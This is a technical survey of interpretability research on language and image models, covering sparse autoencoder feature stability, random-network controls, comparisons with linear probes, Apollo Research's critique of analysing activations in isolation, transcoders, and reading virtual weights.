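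Splitting also affects steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Features with directions close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split one concept among them.

Human concepts also come in levels of generality, so a feature isn't wrong just because it splits into more specific ones. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which partly determines how general the concepts are.

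### Do the same features come back?

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximise total similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

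The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the most similar feature in another run responded to something else.

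In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in 75 per cent of runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and required only the decoder directions to match.

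To see which features matter, the researchers deleted some from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Deleting stable features still did far more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to more superficial properties. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. "Phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the descriptions for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones.

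The type of SAE matters too. All three types in this table had roughly 60 active features per token:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (ignores activations below a learned threshold) | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps only the k largest activations) | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

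The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. Training the TopK version for longer reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Recovering a plane without its features

An unstable feature need not be noise. Suppose some of a network's activations lie in a plane and point in all directions equally often. One SAE learns three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

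(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

With a different seed, it learns the opposite three:

(−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87)

Each dictionary can reconstruct any vector in the plane with at most two active features. The vector (2, 0) is twice the first direction in dictionary one. In dictionary two, it is the sum of twice (0.5, 0.87) and twice (0.5, −0.87). The vector (−2, 0) needs two features in dictionary one and only one in dictionary two. Averaged over all directions, neither dictionary is better.

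The closest pair of features from the two dictionaries has a cosine of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, so none of the features match. Yet both dictionaries span the same plane. The analysis has recovered the plane but not any particular feature in it, and a researcher who labels the three directions in one dictionary would have found three different directions with another seed. A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because anything it can read from the plane is available in both reconstructions.

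Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. They put 80 features in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always found the 80 again, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, evidence suggests that the unstable features from different runs lie in a shared region. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also fit those in other runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another, scoring about 0.7 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. However, by the researchers' measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions,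 so knowing the region narrows down their meaning very little. The researchers also caution that some unstable features may not arise in this way.

Features that recur across training runs aren't accidents of a single run, but they can recur for uninteresting reasons. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that an earlier type of SAE, the archetypal SAE, had seemed stable only because all the runs shared their initialisation. The paper's own method requires each feature's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of 1, which makes dictionaries from different seeds agree more closely. This closer agreement doesn't by itself show that the dictionaries have found the concepts the network uses.

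### Controls with random networks

A method for finding learned concepts should find fewer of them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across the layers, but the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smaller models.

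In a further control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the earlier scores depended on each token always starting from the same vector, as it does in an ordinary random transformer. The random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find. If so, "activates on the word 'however'" correctly describes a feature, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not settle on an exact cause.

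In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Average description scores don't reflect this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they repeated their analysis on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Description scores could still be high, but the share of features that were stable fell sharply.

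In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the network alone. In one version, they kept the cosine between each dictionary direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature. On a test of control, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, it scored 0.73 compared with 0.72.

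These SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the dictionary completely, the control score fell to around 0.6, and in another type of SAE the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. Detection by single features declined less. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

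Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, mainly by finding the common features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests used to evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement on SAEs themselves.

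### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make it easier to train a good probe, particularly when examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks. They simulated a researcher who tries five standard methods on the activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Then they gave the researcher SAE probes as another option.

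With plenty of data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help when examples were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

Ordinary probes on the last token of a text rarely lost to SAE probes. When the SAE probes could use all the tokens, they won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, but that share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The apparent advantage of SAEs had come largely from comparing them with probes that used only the last token.

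SAEs had one modest success. A single feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements, and those labels often turned out to be doubtful. Logistic regression also revealed the problem, but the feature was more accurate on the sentences whose labels a vote among three language models had reversed.

These comparisons cover tasks where the researcher already has a concept and some labelled examples. Unlike a probe, an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the network's true features, if anyone knew them, might give probes only a small advantage.

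### Should a network's concepts match ours?

All these tests compare activations with concepts that people already have. Whether one should expect a match is disputed.

One view is that networks and people deal with the same world and much the same tasks, so their concepts will overlap, and will overlap more as models improve. Huh and colleagues' arguments for convergence support this view, but their measurements compare networks with one another, and networks could share concepts that differ from people's.

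Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that networks have concepts for which people lack words. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that surprised experts. They say people have yet to understand whatever general idea lay behind the move. They accept that models have come closer to human abilities, but expect the gap in concepts to widen again as machines surpass people.

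People may still be able to learn unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words for such concepts, which would also discourage researchers from assuming that a network's concepts match human ones. If a unit in a network correlates with positive and negative sentiment, calling it "sentiment" suggests that it represents the human concept, though the two probably differ.

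Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be enough, since a long description can stand in for a missing word, but they find this impractical, like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Others would prefer a complete map of a network's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not made the worm understandable.

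A more pragmatic view is that a translation only has to be useful. Paulo and Belrose, for example, regard an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model really uses. On this view, a feature that misses French living rooms might be good enough for sorting English property ads but not for monitoring a multilingual service.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested translations by their effects in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding, using examples of a certain kind of answer, such as flattering or deliberately wrong answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant and put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word.

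Averaged over seven kinds of answer, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer explanations closed 83 per cent, and the best of its one-word synonyms closed 39 per cent. The explanations worked better for some words than for others. The word that made the model use "like" very often closed the whole gap, but its explanation closed only 32 per cent.

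Some translations worked without making sense to people. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" is a successful translation by the pragmatic standard, since it reliably controls behaviour, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that it meant "brief".

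## What can activations fail to show about the computation?

A feature can have an accurate label and still not be one of the variables the network computes with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that researchers will probably find such features if they break down one layer's activations without looking at how the network uses them.

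Apollo Research uses "activation space interpretability" to mean work that tries to understand networks by explaining the inputs and outputs of their layers in isolation. The term covers SAEs, the study of single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It excludes methods that use more of the network's structure, such as transcoders, SAEs trained to preserve the network's output, and analyses that combine activations with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes.

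Some researchers deliberately worked from activations alone, using the weights only to calculate them. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) surveyed such methods in *Decomposing Activations into Features*. Each method assumes that the true features have some unusual statistical property and searches for directions that have it. For SAEs, the property is that few features are active at once.

Searching for the features that describe the activations as briefly as possible finds what Apollo Research calls "features of the activations". Apollo Research objects that these may differ from the "features of the model", which make the whole computation simplest. If we draw each feature as a point, with a line to each later feature it helps to compute, the features of the model give the diagram with the fewest lines. Apollo Research's post gives four kinds of example of how the two sets may differ.

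### Four ways to find the wrong features

Activations can contain a pattern that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and returns x + y, and every point (x, y) in the data lies on a circle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, and describe every input with one or two of them. These directions capture the data well, but the network adds x and y in the same way whether or not the point lies on the circle.

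Real data contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use, and activations can preserve the unused ones. Fully explaining the activations may therefore be harder than explaining the network. In an extreme case, Heap and colleagues found easily described features in random transformers, which had learned nothing. They speculate that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. This may not apply to other data. They cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

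Suppose some activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, and an SAE covers the curve with 500 evenly spaced features. The later layers use only 100 directions, 60 of which cover one crucial tenth of the curve. The SAE has 50 features for that tenth, which is too few, and 450 for the rest, where the network uses just 40 directions. The activations alone don't show which part of the curve is crucial. To find that out, you have to look at the later layers. According to Apollo Research, SAEs do cut up a curve in this way in GPT-2 small, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

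**Combinations in place of their parts.** Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles. It encodes each colour and shape as a direction of length 1, all at right angles, so the activation vector for a red square is red + square. Two dictionaries of four features can reconstruct every object perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features active on a red square | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
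| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

An SAE favours the combinations because they are sparser, for the same reason that "lion" could absorb "starts with L". Whether that is the right choice depends on the later layers. Network A has one output for red and another for square, and reads each direction separately. Network B has a single unit that computes

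ReLU(red + square − 1)

where the words stand for the activations along those directions. This equals 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. Colour and shape are the natural variables in network A, and the combination is the natural variable in network B. Yet the two networks can have identical activations in the layer under study, so no analysis of those activations alone can tell them apart.

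Training an SAE for sparsity sometimes favors separate features over combinations. If three features from each of two groups are active together, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active features, while a dictionary of separate features needs only six. But the network may not use the features in the sparser dictionary.

**By-products of a calculation.** Apollo Research's last example is a layer of ten ReLU units that together approximate x². The output weights pick out one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the other nine dimensions have no effect on the result. A version with three units works for x between 0 and 3:

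h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2))
output = 1 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 2 · h₃

At x = 1, 2 and 3, the output is 1, 4 and 9. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the first principal component of the activations is (0.77, 0.59, 0.22), which accounts for 96 per cent of their variance. But as x goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the activation along this direction rises by 1.4 and then 1.6, while the output rises by 3 and then 5. The direction that determines the output is (1, 2, 2). It can be read from the output weights or the gradient of the output, but nothing in the activations singles it out.

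With only one output, a researcher would look at the output weights, so Apollo Research also describes a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. The functions occupy overlapping ten-dimensional spaces, and perhaps only one direction in each space matters later. An SAE might find many directions that look interpretable because each seems related to some task, but that don't match any quantity the layer passes on.

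### A large direction that GPT-2 barely uses

These examples show what could go wrong, not how often it does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested the idea on GPT-2 small. They trained some SAEs in the standard way, to reconstruct the activations of one layer. For others, they put the SAE's output back into the model, froze the model's weights and trained the SAE to minimise

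KL divergence from the model's original output + φ · (the sum of the feature activations)

This "end-to-end" objective doesn't reward the SAE for reconstructing anything that leaves the output unchanged. In a third version, the activations in later layers also had to stay close to the originals. These SAEs, all trained on the same layer, did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| What the SAE has to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
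|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one. It also made finer distinctions, with separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by". The version that also matched later layers had features for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

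In the clearest example, from a later layer, the direction in which activations varied most mainly marked the first token of the text. The researchers replaced the activation along this direction, at every position after the first, with a value from elsewhere in the data. The model's output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tested. Yet the standard SAE used a cluster of 593 features, pointing partly away from this direction, to represent this variation, while the SAE that matched the output and later layers had only two features in that region.

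### Simple features take up more of the activations

Activation analysis can also miss features that the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes/no questions about a list of 32 binary digits. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks had a separate output for each question and learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

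The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50 per cent and the hard one around 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation biases*, 2025). When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components of the activations, a network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard question.

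The hard answer accounted for only a small share of the variance, but the network still used it. The researchers could flip every answer to either question by steering with that question's difference in means. This left the answers to the other question unaffected unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change than flipping the other one.

Suppose a layer encodes one answer as 3 or −3 and another as 1 or −1, where each answer's two values are equally likely and the answers are independent. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first answer explains 90 per cent of the variance but loses half of what the network outputs. Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to be biased in this way, because standard training rewards them for reducing squared error. End-to-end training should reduce the bias, since leaving out the second answer would ruin one of the outputs.

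Most of the gap between the easy and hard answers has two causes. The first is that the networks learned the easy answer first. Teaching them the hard one first narrowed the gap. The second is that there are more ways to compute a hard answer. To check whether exactly one of x and y is true, for example, a network can compute "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x". These methods produce different intermediate activations, so measuring only the final answer misses some of the variance devoted to computing it. When the researchers taught the hard answer first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

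Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, and transformers showed similar biases. But the bias does not always favour simple features. In one experiment, residual networks, a type of image model, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

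The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Under RSA, some networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. Researchers often find similarity between separately trained networks, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may come mainly from the easiest features. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that learning and efficient computation restrict which representations a network can end up with.

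In principle, it could be impossible to read a network's computation from its activations. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, so it can't be read without the key. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a system can therefore compute with features that no simple probe can find. They don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, which may be one reason networks tend to have more readable activations.

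### The features depend on the data

Unlike a network's weights, an SAE's features depend on which texts the researcher runs through the network. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a test on one layer of the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, which is mostly ordinary text, and another on conversations with chatbots, using 32,768 features and 400 million tokens for each. On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, modestly less than the chat SAE's 81 per cent.

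The researchers then tried to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat SAE reconstructed this direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for a dedicated feature to be useful to an SAE trained on it. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model, even though the base model had no chat training. For this concept, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. The evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and model.

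This shows that a dictionary can be incomplete, not that its features are false. One remedy is to train on data that contain the behaviour of interest, but researchers then need to know what they are looking for. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid this choice by training SAEs on text that the model itself had generated. They repeated each training run with a second random seed and counted the features that came back:

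| Model | Model's own text | Instruction datasets | Web-based datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71% | 61–71% | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 13–22% | – |
| GPT-2 | 53% | – | 52–54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | – | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | – | 9–11% |

Features from the model's own text were more reproducible than features from instructions, which are unlike the data these Pythia models were trained on. They were no more reproducible than features from web text, which is closer to most models' training data.

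*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs reach good reconstruction with fairly little data, but their features keep becoming more reproducible with more data. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore stop too early to get stable features.

### Can interventions identify the right features?

One objection to Apollo Research's argument is that researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching the output. This often works. Such an intervention revealed GPT-2's large but unimportant direction, and Lampinen and colleagues used interventions to confirm that both answers mattered. Researchers can also use interventions to check features while they look for better ways to find them.

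But an effect on the output doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's own variables. In the network that adds x and y, moving along the circle from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) changes the output from 1 to 1.4, although the circle plays no part in the computation. Adding the "red square" feature to the activations of a blue circle makes network A report both red and square, and makes network B's unit respond. Both results match the label, so this test can't distinguish the networks. Adding the red direction alone would distinguish them, because only A would respond, but a researcher whose dictionary contains only combinations would first have to think of trying it.

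Interventions also can't show that an explanation is complete. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to change with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a feature that those tools miss. A strong intervention can also mask other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making one cause look like the only one. As a remedy, they propose describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, over varied inputs, and then looking for anything the known features don't explain. They could do this because their networks had only two outputs, but it would be much harder for a language model.

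Interventions therefore weaken the argument in cases where a feature has no effect. They weaken it much less in the other examples, where every feature has some effect but the dictionary divides the computation incorrectly.

### Can several descriptions be right?

Another objection is that "red square" is a good description of a red square, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Someone who wants to know what information a layer contains learns something true from that description. They can also work out the role of colour by noticing that "red square" and "red circle" have the same effect on network A's red output.

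According to *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), if features only have to describe what the activations contain, a clumsy set of features makes the computation harder to follow but isn't misleading. Olah calls a failure to find the simplest description "more of a tax" and worries more about descriptions that replace the network's mechanism with a different one.

This objection shows that "doomed" is too strong, but much of the argument still holds. A layer's individual neurons also contain all of its information, with no reconstruction error, and we can also recover the network's variables from them by studying the later layers. The SAE was supposed to make that work unnecessary, so if we have to regroup its features by their effects on later layers, the activations alone were not enough.

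The wrong grouping can also mislead when the data change. Suppose network A receives a red triangle and encodes the triangle in a new direction at right angles to the others. The network still outputs "red". But if the SAE simply measures the activations along its four directions, "red square" and "red circle" are each active at half strength, although there is no square or circle. The dictionary was accurate for the objects it was trained on but did not capture the rule that the network applies to new ones.

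### Do transcoders and end-to-end training solve the problem?

Apollo Research agrees that methods that use more of the network are an improvement, so it excludes them from its criticism. But it doubts that the existing versions handle all four of its examples. For instance, a transcoder trained on the points on the circle could still divide them into segments, because the circle is in the layer's inputs whether or not the layer uses it.

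Olah built a case in which a transcoder invents a mechanism. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, treating each number separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned this rule. Olah then made 5 per cent of the inputs the same list, p, which was three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to p and output p. Using this feature is sparser, because one active feature replaces three, but the network itself has no special rule for p.

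The extra feature gives the right output at p but computes it differently from the network. Suppose it multiplies p by ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and no other feature is active. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.8, all three outputs fall to 0.8, but in the network only the first output does. Olah therefore also trained the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. This removed the false feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out.

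A transcoder can misrepresent a longer computation in more ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose features write directly to several later layers. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, such transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. The resulting explanation matched the network's behaviour but not the steps that produced it.

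Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to match only the network's final output. Activations in later layers then moved much further from their original values than with a standard SAE, and a different random seed gave quite different features. Requiring the SAEs to match later layers' activations as well largely fixed both problems, but end-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as standard training.

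On balance, these methods support Apollo Research's diagnosis. Information from beyond one layer's activations helps, but matching more of the network's outputs doesn't guarantee finding the right mechanism. Apollo Research suggests two other approaches. Researchers could guess the form of the computation in advance, though they may need good features first. They could also split the weights into parts (parameter decomposition).

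### What the weights leave out

A final objection is that studying weights has its own limitation, because weights don't show what a network's inputs and outputs stand for. The same classifier could separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, or one harmless variety of apple from another, if the measurements followed the same pattern. Nobody can judge how dangerous an error would be without knowing which of these the classifier is sorting.

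This is a good reason to keep using data, but it doesn't answer the argument against studying one layer's activations in isolation. Examples can give meaning to the inputs and outputs of a whole computation just as well as to the directions in a single layer. It is also hard to tell from either weights or activations what a network is missing. If a mushroom classifier ignores a property that distinguishes a deadly species, there may be no feature or mechanism to find, and researchers have to learn that the property matters by studying mushrooms.

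## What can be read directly from the weights?

Because weights are the same for every input, reading them could reveal behaviour that no test input triggers. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the two-unit network:

h₃ = ReLU(x − 1,000)
output = 3 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ − 500 · h₃

If every test uses a value of x below 1,000, the third activation is always zero and the network seems unchanged. But its weights show that the output will drop steeply once x passes 1,000. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program.

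One obstacle to reading the weights directly is that many neurons are polysemantic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately. Researchers try to solve this with transcoders and similar dictionaries, whose units more often have a single meaning.

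The other obstacle would remain even if the dictionary were perfect. Features in different layers are connected through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections between features also overlap, which is called weight superposition. Some large connections may exist only because the model could not fit in the useful ones without them. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

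### Curves and cars in an image model

Olah and colleagues had early success reading the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons detect curves, each at a particular orientation. These neurons receive input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. When both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same positions.

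To test this reading, the researchers set all the weights of curve detectors by hand. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals, although the researchers could not explain many of the smaller weights in the trained network.

Researchers found a car detector that looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network has no separate car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A strong weight from the car detector to one of these neurons therefore helps represent cars and isn't evidence about dogs.

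This work depended on activations too, since the researchers first used images to establish what each neuron responded to.

For neurons more than one layer apart, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices in between and ignored the nonlinear steps. They warn that the result can mislead. The absolute-value rule from the previous section, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, as if x had no effect. In InceptionV1, some neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on, and the weights for the two cases cancelled in the same way.

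### How to calculate a virtual weight

In a transformer, a later layer can read directly what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. The only nonlinear step between them on this direct path is normalisation. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights and call the products virtual weights.

Suppose one unit adds (2, 1) to a two-dimensional residual stream when its activation is 1, and a later unit has input weights (3, −1). The virtual weight between them is

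3 · 2 + (−1) · 1 = 5

If the first unit's activation is 0.5, it directly adds 2.5 to the second unit's input, in any context. Rotating the residual stream is one of the symmetries that make single weights arbitrary. It would change the four original numbers but not the 5.

The same calculation shows how interference arises. Suppose a model with a two-dimensional residual stream has to continue "Barack" with "Obama", "Los" with "Angeles" and "Hong" with "Kong". It embeds the first words as (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and its unembedding uses the same three vectors for the matching continuations. The virtual weights are:

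| | Obama | Angeles | Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Los | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hong | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Only the weights on the diagonal are useful. The 0.8 from "Los" to "Kong" is interference, since "Los Kong" never occurs. No choice of vectors would give ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, because that table would have rank three, and a product of matrices that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two.

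### Attention heads as lookup tables

Elhage and colleagues used such products to study one-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. They calculated two for each head:

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E
W_U W_O W_V W_E

An attention head's query-key product gives the attention score for any pair of tokens, and its output-value product gives how much attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Both have a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up the entry for any pair of tokens. In one example, the current token is "K", the head attends back to "Israel", and this raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

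Most heads mainly copied tokens, which Elhage and colleagues measured using the eigenvalues of the output-value product. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a combination of tokens raises that combination's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree, though the researchers caution that a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

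Elhage and colleagues also found errors by inspecting the weights. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". How strongly it attends to "keep" depends on the current word, "in" or "at", but its effect on the next word's score depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often saw such combinations among the largest entries.

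Even so, few people could read a whole model in this form. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one output-value product has around 2.5 billion entries. A zero entry may mean only that another head already performs the same function. Most language models also have MLP layers, which the researchers had found much harder to understand.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, which they trained on English text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million weights, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation and biases so that each path through the model is an exact product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer's neurons with a transcoder with 4,096 features, and added a separate correction for whatever the transcoder failed to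 reproduce.

They then calculated every virtual weight. The model's inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, which makes 5,120 in total.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output scores | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to output scores | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output scores, through four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
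| Inputs to features, through four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attention between inputs, four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model. This form is larger because every pair of units has its own number, whereas in the original all the pairs share the residual stream.

For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output score is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

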